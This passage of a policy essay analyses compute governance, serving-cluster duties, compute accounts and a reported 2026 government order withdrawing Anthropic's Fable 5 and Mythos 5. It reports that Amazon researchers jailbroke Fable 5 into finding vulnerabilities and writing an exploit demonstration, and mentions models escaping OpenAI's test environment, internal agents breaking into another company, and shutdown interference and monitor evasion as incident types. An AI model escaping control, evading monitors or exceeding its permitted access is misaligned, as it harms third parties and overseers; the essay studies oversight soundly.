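Providers promise to keep customers' information confidential, and privacy law often requires them to. European courts have twice struck down agreements that let companies send Europeans' personal data to the US, because US privacy protections were too weak. Foreign customers know that American intelligence agencies can demand data from American providers. Microsoft reported that in 2022 the US government used its foreign surveillance powers to order access to more than 42,000 accounts.

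Defenders of the scheme reply that it collects information about companies, which privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation protect much less than information about people. *Closing the Remote Access Loop* adds that banks collect customers' details and report suspicious activity without anyone calling it financial surveillance. But banks see every payment, which makes the comparison less reassuring. A compute provider would know much less about its customers' business, as long as the law required it to collect only their identities and the chip-hours they used.

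Egan and Heim's list includes some personal data, such as the home addresses and birth dates of a company's owners. A high threshold means this affects few people, most of whom have already given the same details to a bank. To reduce the conflict between legal systems, Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could report to the government of the allied country where the customer is based. That government would then share some of the information with the US. A French developer renting from Amazon, for example, would deal with French officials. The 2024 proposal would instead have required identity checks on every French customer of an American cloud, even someone renting one small server, which is hard to justify by the risks of frontier AI.

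## Oversight of the clusters that serve models

A cloud company's records can show that a developer rents a large cluster, but not which model the developer runs there or whether its safeguards work. A government could instead place duties on the company that operates the serving cluster. This approach suits closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, because everyone who uses one depends on machines that the developer or its partners control. One order to the operator therefore affects every user, and nobody has to read their requests.

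### Why a popular model needs so many chips

Suppose a service gives a billion answers a day, each 1,000 tokens long, from a model with 10¹¹ active parameters. That takes 2 × 10²³ FLOP a day, or about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. At 10% utilisation, the service needs about 23,000 H100s, nearly as many as the 29,000 that could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in 100 days. Models that reason at length before answering need several times more chips.

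A popular service is about as hard to hide as a large training run, and it keeps operating after a 100-day run would have ended. Much of the hardware also belongs to the few cloud companies that OpenAI and Anthropic rent from.

Each copy of a finished model can run independently on one or a few servers, so inference does not need one huge cluster. A developer can spread its copies over dozens of sites, and a rule that covers only sites above a certain size might miss some of them. It seems better to put the duty on the operator, who normally controls which model each site loads and who can use it.

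The number of chips needed to serve a model also depends on the number of users. Someone who stole the weights could run a private copy on a few servers, and no duty imposed on the model's public service would affect that copy.

### What a regulator could require

Four duties make sense for a company that serves a frontier model:

- keep a record of which models are running, where, and on how much compute
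- prove that the safeguards are switched on
- keep logs of incidents
- be able to withdraw a model quickly

The record would give investigators a starting point after an incident. It would also show whether a company was running a model on 20,000 chips after describing it as a small trial.

To check safeguards, inspectors could send their own test requests to the live service and see whether the filters block them. This requires no customer data, but it only shows whether the filters worked for those requests on that day. Continuous proof would need secure hardware that the main model services do not yet offer.

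Companies must keep some data to maintain incident logs. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it required customers to let it retain their data for 30 days so that it could study attempts to get around the safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says this policy has real drawbacks because some customers dislike it.

By late 2026, the law covered these duties unevenly. Ansari compared the EU AI Act, President Biden's revoked executive order and the UK's emerging code of practice, and found that all three set their thresholds by training compute and none imposed duties on inference. Ansari seems right about what triggers the rules, but some duties continue once a model is in service.

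| Possible requirement | Closest legal duty in late 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Record of models and compute | EU providers document training compute and energy use | No equivalent record for serving |
| Proof that safeguards are on | EU providers must reduce systemic risks, and large developers under SB 53 must follow their published frameworks | No continuous proof |
| Incident logs | Incident reports in the EU, California, New York and Illinois | No general duty to log lesser events |
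| Ability to withdraw a model | The European Commission can ask a provider to withdraw one | No duty to build and test the means |

Article 93 of the AI Act gives the Commission the power to request that a provider withdraw a model, and the Commission can fine a provider that ignores such a request. This power does not itself require providers to be ready for a withdrawal. In a statement published by the Office of Representative Lieu, a supporter of a US bill on the subject says that no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down.

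### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government tested this enforcement point in June 2026, without a law written for the purpose. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected partners for defensive security work.

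The government then learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed online.

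In a story dated 10:29 that evening, the Associated Press reported that the models were offline (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). So within about five hours, the order had stopped a service that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

Access returned in stages:

1. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* quotes his letter, which also covered the foreign staff of those organisations and of Anthropic.
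2. On 30 June, the government lifted the controls on both models.
3. On 1 July, Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide, 19 days after the order.

In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless coding requests than before. The service passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models for testing, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and compute for joint research.

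The withdrawal extended to cloud platforms that resell Anthropic's models. When the controls ended, Anthropic said it would restore access on Amazon's AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as quickly as possible, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that customers there regained it soon after 1 July. Anthropic did not say in its announcements who switched the models off on those platforms. This would matter if a developer refused to help, because a government might then have to order each cloud company separately to stop serving the model.

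### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company, confidentially and with immediate effect, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Law professor Rozenshtein notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that the department had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China, but that this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

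Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions that Commerce cited. The first, 15 CFR 744.22, concerns military-intelligence uses by people from specified countries, including China and Russia. It fits poorly with an order that covered every foreign national, including Canadians and Japanese. The second, 50 USC 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

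A deeper problem is whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner sends Fable 5 a question. US law does treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that the government might have meant to control:

- The weights are the clearest fit, because they are the technology itself. But they never leave the servers, so controlling them would affect Anthropic's foreign staff and not its customers.
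- Some of the model's answers might count as technology if they contained information needed to develop a controlled item, such as equipment for cyberattacks. This would justify blocking those answers. To block all foreign access, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters were inadequate.
- Access to the running model is what the order actually restricted. Export controls have not traditionally covered the use of American software over the internet, which is why the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January.

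The government could argue that access to a model amounts to releasing it, because a competitor can train its own model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese companies do this. An essay in Harvard Law Review replies that export law does not treat giving a foreigner in the US a finished program as a deemed export, although a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct some of the source code from it. By the same reasoning, access to a model should not count as a deemed export just because its answers can be used to copy it. The essay calls the government's probable reading a considerable stretch.

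The reading is also hard to reconcile with the same department's remote-access rule of November, which still does not treat renting out chips as an export. Under that rule, a Chinese company could rent several hundred H100s abroad without anyone needing a licence, yet in June Anthropic had needed one to let a Canadian use Fable 5, even for harmless requests. A legal technology company sued over the June order on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later, while the legal theory was still in dispute.

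### What the order achieved

The mechanism worked impressively in this case. Two frontier models became unavailable the same evening, without anyone inspecting a data centre, counting FLOP or reading a customer's messages. The order named the models, so it didn't matter how much compute Anthropic had used to train them.

The order also excluded Americans, although Commerce wanted to exclude only foreigners, because Anthropic knew its users' accounts but not their nationalities. The easing of the order for Mythos 5 two weeks later worked better because that model's customers were a short list of known organisations. For a model with hundreds of millions of users, a narrower order would require identity checks on ordinary people, a much greater intrusion than the checks Egan and Heim proposed for large compute customers.

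People disagree about how much danger the order prevented. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, described the jailbreak as enabling "operability of a cyber weapon" and said Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or pull the model. Anthropic tested other models and found that all of them could write the same exploit demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. If it is right, though, the order took away little that an attacker could not get elsewhere, and the security teams using Mythos 5 lost a good tool for two weeks or more.

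Amazon has invested in Anthropic, but its researchers' findings about Anthropic's model still reached the government. One case doesn't show how cloud companies will usually behave, but it is evidence against assuming that they will always cover for developers they have invested in.

The process behind the order was weak. Anthropic says that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had provided only verbal evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that no such review was required (S&P Global, 2026). Just Security calls the order's breadth unprecedented.

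It also changed how other companies behaved. On 2 June, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary scheme for testing frontier models and explicitly stated that it authorised no licensing requirement. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The government reportedly cleared a broad release in early July. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that, after what had happened to Anthropic, OpenAI could hardly treat the request as optional. That seems fair, though OpenAI may also have had its own reasons to cooperate.

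Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for Lawfare, that the administration has not published the testing framework for this informal system, so it is unclear which models the framework covers and whether companies may share models with foreign governments. An industry source told Axios that foreign buyers would find it harder to commit to American AI if Washington seemed able to switch it off (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026).

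Anthropic objected publicly but complied within hours, so the case provides little evidence about companies that resist. If a developer refused to comply, the government would have to turn to the cloud companies, and a provider that disconnected a whole cluster would also stop every other model running on it.

### A bill with an off switch and an appeal

Anthropic said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in statute. The *AI Kill Switch Act*, which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the US House in July 2026, is an early attempt at such a process but has not become law.

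The bill would require covered companies to maintain the technical ability to stop inference on a model, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. They would have 15 days to report a serious incident. The Secretary of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules and would have to consider less drastic measures, such as slowing the service, disabling one capability or moving users to an earlier version. The Secretary would also have to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

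After an incident, the Secretary could order a company to take action proportionate to the danger. The company would have to preserve the weights and operating data, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. The government would have to verify compliance by audit, inspection or similar means and report to Congress. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order. A company that defied an order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

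These procedures would fix much of what went wrong in June, but they probably would not have applied. The bill's list of incidents covers a model that interferes with its own shutdown, hides its actions from monitors, escapes control, or causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended conduct. A user tricking a model into finding software flaws does not clearly fit any of these, so a government worried about a jailbreak might use export controls again.

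The bill covers a system if developing it took more than $100 million of computing power at market prices, and if the company offers it to others and earns at least $500 million a year from it. At $2 an hour for an H100 and 40% utilisation, $100 million buys about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

### Compute accounts

Withdrawing a model from its users does not stop its developer from training another. After Fable 5 was withdrawn on 12 June, nothing in the order prevented Anthropic from using the chips that had been serving it to train the next model. A regulator who cares about the pace of AI development needs to know how a company divides its chips between serving customers and research.

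*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) makes a four-step proposal to let AI companies slow down in a way that others can check. Companies would regularly publish how they divide their chips between improving models and serving customers. To slow down, a company would move some chips from the first use to the second, while keeping all its chips and continuing to earn money from them.

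**1. Log every workload.** The company keeps a database that accounts for all the compute it uses, in chip-hours. Each entry records the type of chip and the time, along with details that depend on the kind of work:

| Type of work | Other details in the log |
|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner, code and datasets, any agent that started the job, and any jobs or agents that it started |
| Serving customers | Account, model, number of tokens, and whether the output feeds into training |
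| Internal use of models | Account, model, number of tokens, whether the output feeds into training, and any AI research jobs launched |
| Monitoring | Owner, model, number of tokens, and the workloads it monitors |

The company also keeps transcripts of inference, except for customers who have agreed that it will not retain their data.

**2. Add up and classify.** The company converts hours on different chips into one unit, such as H100-equivalents. By TPP, a B200 counts as about 2.3 H100s, so a research job that used 1,000 B200s for ten hours would add about 23,000 H100-hours. AI classifiers and human reviewers then decide which work counts as capabilities research, and the company estimates how much of its hardware was idle.

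The third step is to publish a disclosure, perhaps every two weeks, that gives the shares, the conversion rates between chips, the method and the estimated error. It also describes about 30 projects outside capabilities research, chosen at random with probability proportional to their compute.

**4. Verify.** An independent auditor checks the disclosure.

In Dean and Larsen's illustration, a company that is not slowing down spends 66% of its compute on capabilities research. After it slows down, it spends 20% on capabilities research and 51% on serving customers. A more detailed breakdown of its compute before the slowdown has 64% for capabilities research, 19% for customers, 4% for classifiers that look for misuse, 4% for other research and 7% for idle hardware. The last 2% is customer inference whose output feeds back into training, which presumably accounts for the difference between 64%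 and 66%.

These accounts could also supply some of the serving records that current laws do not require. The entries for customer inference show which model ran and for how long, and the monitoring entries show which workloads the safeguards covered. A regulator could ask why a large service had no matching monitoring entries, but it could not infer much from low monitoring compute, because efficient filters like Anthropic's need very little.

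### How much the accounts can prove

The hardest part is defining capabilities research. Dean and Larsen include any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. The central cases are experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering training data, training stronger models, and any internal inference that supports these. They admit that a precise definition is difficult, but argue that the exact boundary matters little as long as a company cannot get large capability gains from work that falls outside it. A company would still have to make thousands of judgements about what counts, and it would usually benefit from judging its own work leniently.

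The random sample of 30 projects limits this somewhat. If a share *q* of the compute that a company labels as other research is really capabilities research, then:

Chance that the sample includes a mislabelled project = 1 − (1 − *q*)³⁰

At *q* = 10%, the chance is about 96%. At 2%, it is 45% for one disclosure but about 97% over six disclosures, which take roughly three months. These figures assume that the samples are independent and the descriptions are honest. Someone reading about the mislabelled project must also recognise it.

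Dean and Larsen do not think basic auditing is robust enough when a company has strong reasons to cheat. They estimate that auditors could limit the error to about 6% with additional measures. If that means 6% of total compute, a company that reported 20% for capabilities research might be using 26%, which is still far below 66%. The accounts would then be accurate enough to confirm a large shift in how a company uses its chips.

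They would be much worse at ruling out a single training run. For a company with a million H100-equivalents, 6% is 60,000 chips. At 40% utilisation, those chips would complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 48 days. A treaty that banned such runs would need some other way to detect them.

Shares of compute can also mislead when a company is growing. If a developer cut capabilities research from 66% of its compute to 20% while its fleet tripled, the research would still use the equivalent of 60% of the original fleet, a drop of only about a tenth. The disclosure therefore needs to give total compute as well as the percentages.

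An outsider could check that total against other evidence. If a developer rents its chips, the logged hours plus the idle hours should match what its cloud companies billed. A developer that owns its chips would have no comparable bill. The independent estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) have wide ranges, so an outsider could use them to spot an implausible figure but not a modest understatement.

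As a first step, Dean and Larsen suggest putting the disclosures in the safety frameworks that SB 53 already requires, but they want to move the disclosures soon to a channel with serious liability, such as financial reports. The move makes sense because SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is less than the cost of renting 29,000 H100s for a day. They expect that real liability would lead chief executives and boards to check the figures carefully to protect themselves.

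### A model that only its developer uses

A developer can use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. Employees may have it write code, run experiments or generate training data. Most of the tools in this section work badly for internal use because they depend on somebody outside the company using the model.

The June order restricted internal use of Mythos 5 only by nationality, barring Anthropic's foreign employees until 26 June but not its American employees. The federal testing scheme relies on companies submitting models up to 30 days before public release, according to Techdirt, so a model kept inside the company might never reach the government. The AI Kill Switch Act covers companies that make a system available to third parties and earn revenue from it, which seems to leave out a system that only its developer uses, even if the developer sells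 other models.

Existing laws do somewhat better. The risk summaries that large developers must send California under SB 53 cover internal use. The EU AI Act also applies, with narrow exceptions, to internally deployed systems, according to research that Ansari cites, but nobody has worked out in detail what this requires when a company runs its own model. Under both laws, officials depend mainly on what the developer chooses to examine and report.

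Compute accounts are best suited to overseeing internal use, because a company would have to log that use as a separate category. If a developer's coding agents started using a new model to design and launch training experiments, the log would link each agent to the jobs it started, and an auditor could see how much research the model was doing and when it began. Dean and Larsen suggest that the same records could help verify a deployment lag, a period in which a company waits before putting a new model to certain uses.

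The accounts are less useful for spotting danger. Ten thousand agents, each producing 100 tokens a second on a model with 10¹¹ active parameters, would need about 2,000 H100s at 10% utilisation. That is 0.2% of a fleet of a million, far below the accounts' 6% error. The models that escaped from OpenAI's test environment in July could have used a tiny share of its chips and still broken into another company. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research organisation, has called for mandatory incident reporting, powers to investigate and greater visibility into internal deployments. Reporting and investigation would deal with an escape more directly than a fortnightly table of chip-hours.

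### A small company that hosts an open-weight model

A company that rents eight servers, with 64 H100s in total, and sells access to Llama 3.1 405B could produce about 680,000 answers a day at 10% utilisation, each 1,000 tokens long. That is enough for a real business, but a very small one next to OpenAI or Google.

The company could easily say which model it runs and on how many chips. A full compute account would add little, since nearly every hour would go to serving customers. Even if the company secretly used all its chips for training for a year, at 40% utilisation it would perform only about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, a fifth of the estimate for DeepSeek's R1. A sensible rule would exempt it from fortnightly disclosures and outside audits, which would cost it a lot and produce information that hardly anyone needs.

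An order to withdraw the model would work only on this company's servers. Its customers could move to another host the same day or run the model themselves, and Meta could not switch off those copies. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls on open-weight models can work only at the right chokepoints. The US testing framework reportedly excludes open models.

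The host can still screen requests, close an abusive customer's account and report serious incidents. Ansari finds that further training can remove safeguards built into a model, while controls on the platform can remain. A customer who uploaded a modified version of Llama would still have to get past the host's filter, at least until they moved the model to their own server.

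## What a focus on large clusters misses and costs

A regulator who starts with the largest clusters has little interest in a small company that hosts an open-weight model. This is mostly an advantage, because it spares thousands of harmless businesses the paperwork. But the regulator can also miss dangerous work done at a small scale and spend time on very large work that is harmless.

### Five cases

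Each enforcement point can be tested by asking the same question. If everyone obeys the rule and reports honestly, does somebody with the power to stop the work have a reason to look at it? If so, the rule has either caught dangerous work or raised a false alarm about harmless work. The test favors the rule because it ignores people who lie.

Consider five projects:

- Frontier run: a developer rents 120,000 H100s in one data centre and trains a general-purpose model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 40% utilisation, this takes 48 days.
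- Efficient model: another developer uses 4,000 rented H100s for 58 days, or 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The model turns out to be very good at breaking into computers, and the developer sells access to it.
- Small host: a company rents 100 H100s and serves about a million answers a day from Llama 3.1 405B. One of its customers is running a fraud.
- Internal agents: a frontier developer runs 10,000 agents on 2,000 of the million H100s it rents. Some of them break into another company's network.
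- Climate model: a public laboratory trains a model that can only predict the climate, with the same chips and the same number of FLOP as the frontier run.

The climate model is deliberately extreme so that it differs from the frontier run only in purpose. The table applies a training threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP to any kind of model, the 2023 capacity threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second, and an identity check for cloud customers who reach 10²⁶ FLOP. It also includes duties on large public services and screening by whoever serves the model.

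| Enforcement point | Frontier run | Efficient model | Small host | Internal agents | Climate model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | Caught | Missed | Missed | Partly, through company-wide duties | False alarm |
| Cluster | Caught | Missed | Missed | Site only | False alarm |
| Customer account | Caught | Missed | Missed | Customer only | False alarm |
| Serving cluster | Missed until release | Caught if popular | Missed | Partly, with compute accounts | No alarm |
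| Inference call | Missed until release | Some misuse caught | Some misuse caught | Only if the developer screens its own agents | No alarm |

The three rules that catch the frontier run during training also wrongly flag the climate model, because the count of chips or operations is the same for both. California and the EU avoid this by covering only general-purpose models, but then someone has to state what the model is for, and that can't be checked from the chip count. As with the weather service's supercomputer, registration would be a small burden on the laboratory, but a ban would leave it without its machine.

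Lower thresholds would cover more clusters, but the capacity threshold would have to fall 25-fold to include the efficient model's cluster and 1,000-fold to include the small host's. The 1,000-fold cut would bring in thousands more data centres, most of them probably doing little AI work. Even then, the regulator would learn only that a company had 100 chips. Finding the fraud would still require the host to screen requests or a victim to complain.

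The internal agents are the hardest case because officials may know exactly where the developer's million chips are without knowing what 0.2% of them are doing.

### Small models, private machines and other countries

Specialised models can be dangerous with very little compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of MegaSyn, a tool for designing drugs. When researchers used it to look for toxic molecules instead, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical agents. A lower threshold for biology and chemistry models would help somewhat. But regulators would have to verify how much of a model's training data came from the sensitive field, and according to the article, some of these models may need so little compute that no threshold is practical.

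The number of missed models will probably grow. Sastry and colleagues expect better hardware and software to erode many compute governance mechanisms over time. *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 essay, compares thresholds with American banking law, which applies stricter rules to larger banks. Banks generally want to grow anyway, whereas AI developers already want to cut their compute costs, so a threshold gives them one more reason to use less compute.

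The extra incentive seems small except close to the threshold. A developer planning a run of 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP might well trim it to 9.9 × 10²⁵ to avoid some reports, but one planning a run ten times as large would have to give up a lot of capability to do the same. The essay's broader point about efficiency now has better support, because one leading developer has trained most of its models for the year below 10²⁶ FLOP.

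Supporters of compute governance partly accept the gap in oversight of privately owned machines on purpose. Sastry and colleagues propose limiting its mechanisms to AI chips and leaving ordinary computers alone. This seems right, since the alternative is to monitor people's laptops, but it means nobody oversees a model small enough to run on one. If the small host bought its 100 H100s instead of renting them, no cloud company would check its identity either, although the host could still screen its own customers.

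A national rule may also miss providers in other countries, and developers can spread their work over several sites. An international agreement could close some of this gap, but reaching one could be slow. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) points to the nuclear precedent, where eleven years passed between the first US proposal for international control of nuclear material in 1946 and the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency coming into force. Countries that are building their own AI industries may not want to join. France's AI Commission complained that President Biden's executive order reinforced American dominance by slowing other countries down.

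### What compliance costs

Supporters of thresholds say they are the least burdensome option available. Belfield argues that developers below the threshold face none of the extra duties, and that compliance would cost those above it a small fraction of what they spend on development. The Center for Data Innovation, however, calls an over-broad definition a "compliance tax", because developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk would have to pay for risk frameworks, audits and reports.

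A rough calculation suggests both can be right. Suppose compliance takes 20 people at $300,000 each, or $6 million a year. That is about 4% of the $140 million in chip rental for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, but 43% of the $14 million for a run of 10²⁵. For a company with $500 million in revenue, it is 1.2% of revenue. With a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, the revenue test would therefore do more than the compute test to limit the burden.

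Cloud companies' costs depend on what the law requires. Heim and colleagues focus their scheme on frontier AI, so the checks cover only a few very large customers. A provider with 1,000 H100s would hardly be affected by a duty that starts at 10²⁶ FLOP, because its whole fleet would need eight years to do that much computation. By contrast, the 2024 American proposal to make providers identify every foreign customer would have burdened small providers as well.

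Mistaken or clumsy enforcement can do much more harm than creating paperwork. Three days after the June order against Anthropic, a group of cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift it. According to ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026), they argued that the order could help America's adversaries. They had lost access along with everyone else, though their use was harmless.

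### What a government may ask a cloud company to reveal

The US Constitution limits what a government can demand from cloud companies, though courts have not yet applied those limits to compute monitoring. In *Compute Monitoring*, Lu (2025) examines two of them: the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches and the First Amendment's protection of speech, which includes a right not to speak. How these limits apply depends heavily on what the government wants to know.

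| Information demanded | Is it an unlawful search? | Is it compelled speech? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's identity, payments and chip use | Probably not | Probably not |
| Provider's opinion on whether a model is dangerous | Depends on what the provider has to inspect | Possibly, because it is a judgement |
| Encrypted code and data | Probably, without a warrant | Probably, if the provider has to build a way in |

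The first row rests on well-established law. In 1979 the Supreme Court held that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in the phone numbers they dial, because the phone company records them for its own business. A cloud company's record of chip-hours is similar. The government may also require businesses to disclose uncontroversial facts if the burden is reasonable.

The second row is a problem for the 2024 proposal, which would have required providers to report foreign customers' training runs partly according to what the model might be capable of, without saying how anyone would determine that.

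A provider that searches a customer's files only because the law requires it may count as an agent of the government. In cases about images of child abuse, federal appeals courts have split over whether officials need a warrant to open a file that software flagged but no employee viewed. A regulator who examined a customer's data because a workload classifier had flagged the job could also be challenged for not having a warrant.

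Lu's speech argument, in the third row, is the most contestable. It treats encryption software as partly an expression of a company's views on privacy, while other scholars say that purely functional code is not protected speech. The FBI and Apple fought over a similar question in 2016, when the FBI wanted Apple to write software that would unlock an iPhone. The FBI got in another way, so the court never settled the question.

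Lu concedes that limiting reports to usage figures makes compute governance less useful. Among the five cases, the information that a government can most safely demand is identical for the frontier run and the climate model, and the code and data that would distinguish them have the strongest legal protection. The practical solution is for the government to ask the customer what it is doing and search only when there is other evidence.

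### Trade secrets

Companies also object to revealing their own information. xAI sued California over AB 2013, a law that requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data. The company argues that the law violates the Constitution by taking its trade secrets without compensation and by compelling speech (Sokhansanj, 2026, *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*).

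In March 2026, a federal court refused to suspend the law while the case continued. According to Lawfare, xAI had not shown that such general disclosures threatened any trade secret, and the company appealed. The ruling is mildly encouraging for regulators who want a training total to two significant digits. It has little bearing on a detailed log of a developer's research projects, which would be much more useful to competitors. A confidential report to a regulator carries less risk than a public one if the regulator can keep the data safe. Bernabei and colleagues ask who the verifiers would be and why companies should trust them. Legislators would have to answer both questions before requiring anything like a full workload log.

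### What a government has the authority to order

A reporting duty and a power to block models need very different legal support. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, consider a US requirement that developers get government approval before training or releasing a dangerous model. They conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law, because American courts expect clear authorisation for decisions of great economic and political importance.

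They think such a law could survive a free-speech challenge. In their view, the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights, and it does not cover hardware at all. Classifying AI research as secret would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. If they are right, regulating AI through chips is legally safer than regulating it through ideas, an advantage that supporters of compute governance mention less often than chip counts and satellite images.

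Mark and Scher expect slow agency rulemaking to be the main obstacle to an approval scheme. Congress can partly fix this. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests letting agencies issue a rule first and take public comments afterwards, as BIS did with its remote-access rule in November. The drawback is that affected companies can comment only after the rule binds them.

The June order was even faster, and critics with different politics objected to how the government issued it. The free-market R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that the order amounted to mandatory pre-clearance, which the president's own executive order had just ruled out. The progressive Center for American Progress objects that the president took control of model releases without explicit authority from Congress and in near-total secrecy.

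### More power for a few companies and for the state

Large clusters are convenient to regulate because few companies run them, but regulation can concentrate the market further. An established cloud company already has lawyers and compliance staff, while a new competitor has to hire them. Microsoft publicly supported identity checks for cloud customers in 2023. Its support suggests that the largest providers expected to be able to comply, though that doesn't make the checks a bad idea.

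Export rules can also favour American providers directly. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, but exempted qualifying users headquartered in the US. An American cloud company may therefore find it easier than a local one to open a data centre in Malaysia. Using cloud companies as enforcers would also give them influence over customers that they sometimes compete with or partly own.

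The state also gains the power to stop a popular service with one letter. It may use that power for bad reasons, and the public may be unable to tell. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to loosen contract terms that barred the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. As the R Street Institute recounts, President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using the models, and the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation it had never applied to an American company. The two sides were still in court when the June order arrived.

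None of this proves that the order was retaliation, but without a published standard or evidence, outsiders could not easily rule it out. A statute could require the government to apply the same test to every company, but abuse is harder to prevent when the power depends on confidential letters.

### Business moving abroad

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* acknowledges that data centres and cloud companies could move to countries with looser rules, because customers use compute over the internet. The clearest examples so far are Chinese companies renting chips in third countries to get round export controls. Those companies could not buy the chips at home, so their behaviour is weak evidence that an ordinary reporting duty would drive a developer away.

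The risk that developers will build elsewhere depends on what the rule applies to. A developer can avoid one country's limit on data centres by building them in another, but the EU's duties apply to anyone who puts a model on the European market, wherever it was built. A developer could avoid those duties by withdrawing from Europe, but it would lose its customers there.

Like Egan and Heim, Belfield would reserve advanced chips for countries with adequate rules. Belfield would also make companies' access to the chips conditional on compliance.

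Unpredictable government orders may do more damage than routine paperwork. Rozenshtein warned in June that a long ban could weaken confidence in the American AI industry, and that barring foreign staff from new models would make it harder to recruit people from abroad. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the government struggled to maintain its restriction on Anthropic because customers could get comparable capabilities elsewhere. Anthropic's new safeguards also contributed to the decision to lift the restriction.

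### Rules on harmful uses

The main alternative to compute governance is to regulate how people use AI, regardless of what chips it runs on. *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* recommends amending existing laws where AI creates gaps, and developing technical standards and better practices for testing models. It would keep compute thresholds only for reporting at the frontier.

The essay also argues that if lawmakers keep raising the threshold, they will cover only the biggest companies, which already test their models, while leaving it alone will eventually cover much of the industry. The first objection looked stronger in 2024 than it does now. Models have since escaped from the test environments of several of those companies, so it is worth having someone outside check their work.

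Some laws already regulate how AI is used. The Center for Data Innovation cites Colorado's statute and California's rules on automated decisions, along with changes to Illinois's Human Rights Act. These laws address harms such as discrimination and misuse of data, which have almost nothing to do with training compute. A bank can discriminate with a model that runs on one server, and a law about lending decisions applies directly to the bank.

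In the five cases, a rule on uses does very well at avoiding false alarms, because predicting the climate gives no one grounds to sue or prosecute a climate model's developers. The rule also covers the customer who commits fraud through the small host, whether the chips are rented or owned. California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows that ordinary law can be used against a developer whose agents break into another company.

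The weakness of regulating harmful uses is that a law against fraud or hacking, for example, usually takes effect after someone has suffered harm and investigators have found the culprit. That delay is acceptable when courts can compensate the victims and punishment deters others, but the approach works poorly against a biological attack, where the damage could be irreversible and the attacker may not fear punishment. To find harmful uses earlier, officials would have to watch individual requests, which raises problems of volume, context and privacy.

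The two approaches can also support each other. A court deciding whether a developer was negligent must consider what harm the developer could have foreseen. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that very high training compute could count as evidence that serious misuse was foreseeable, even if no statute sets a FLOP threshold.

### Using coarse limits to decide where to look closely

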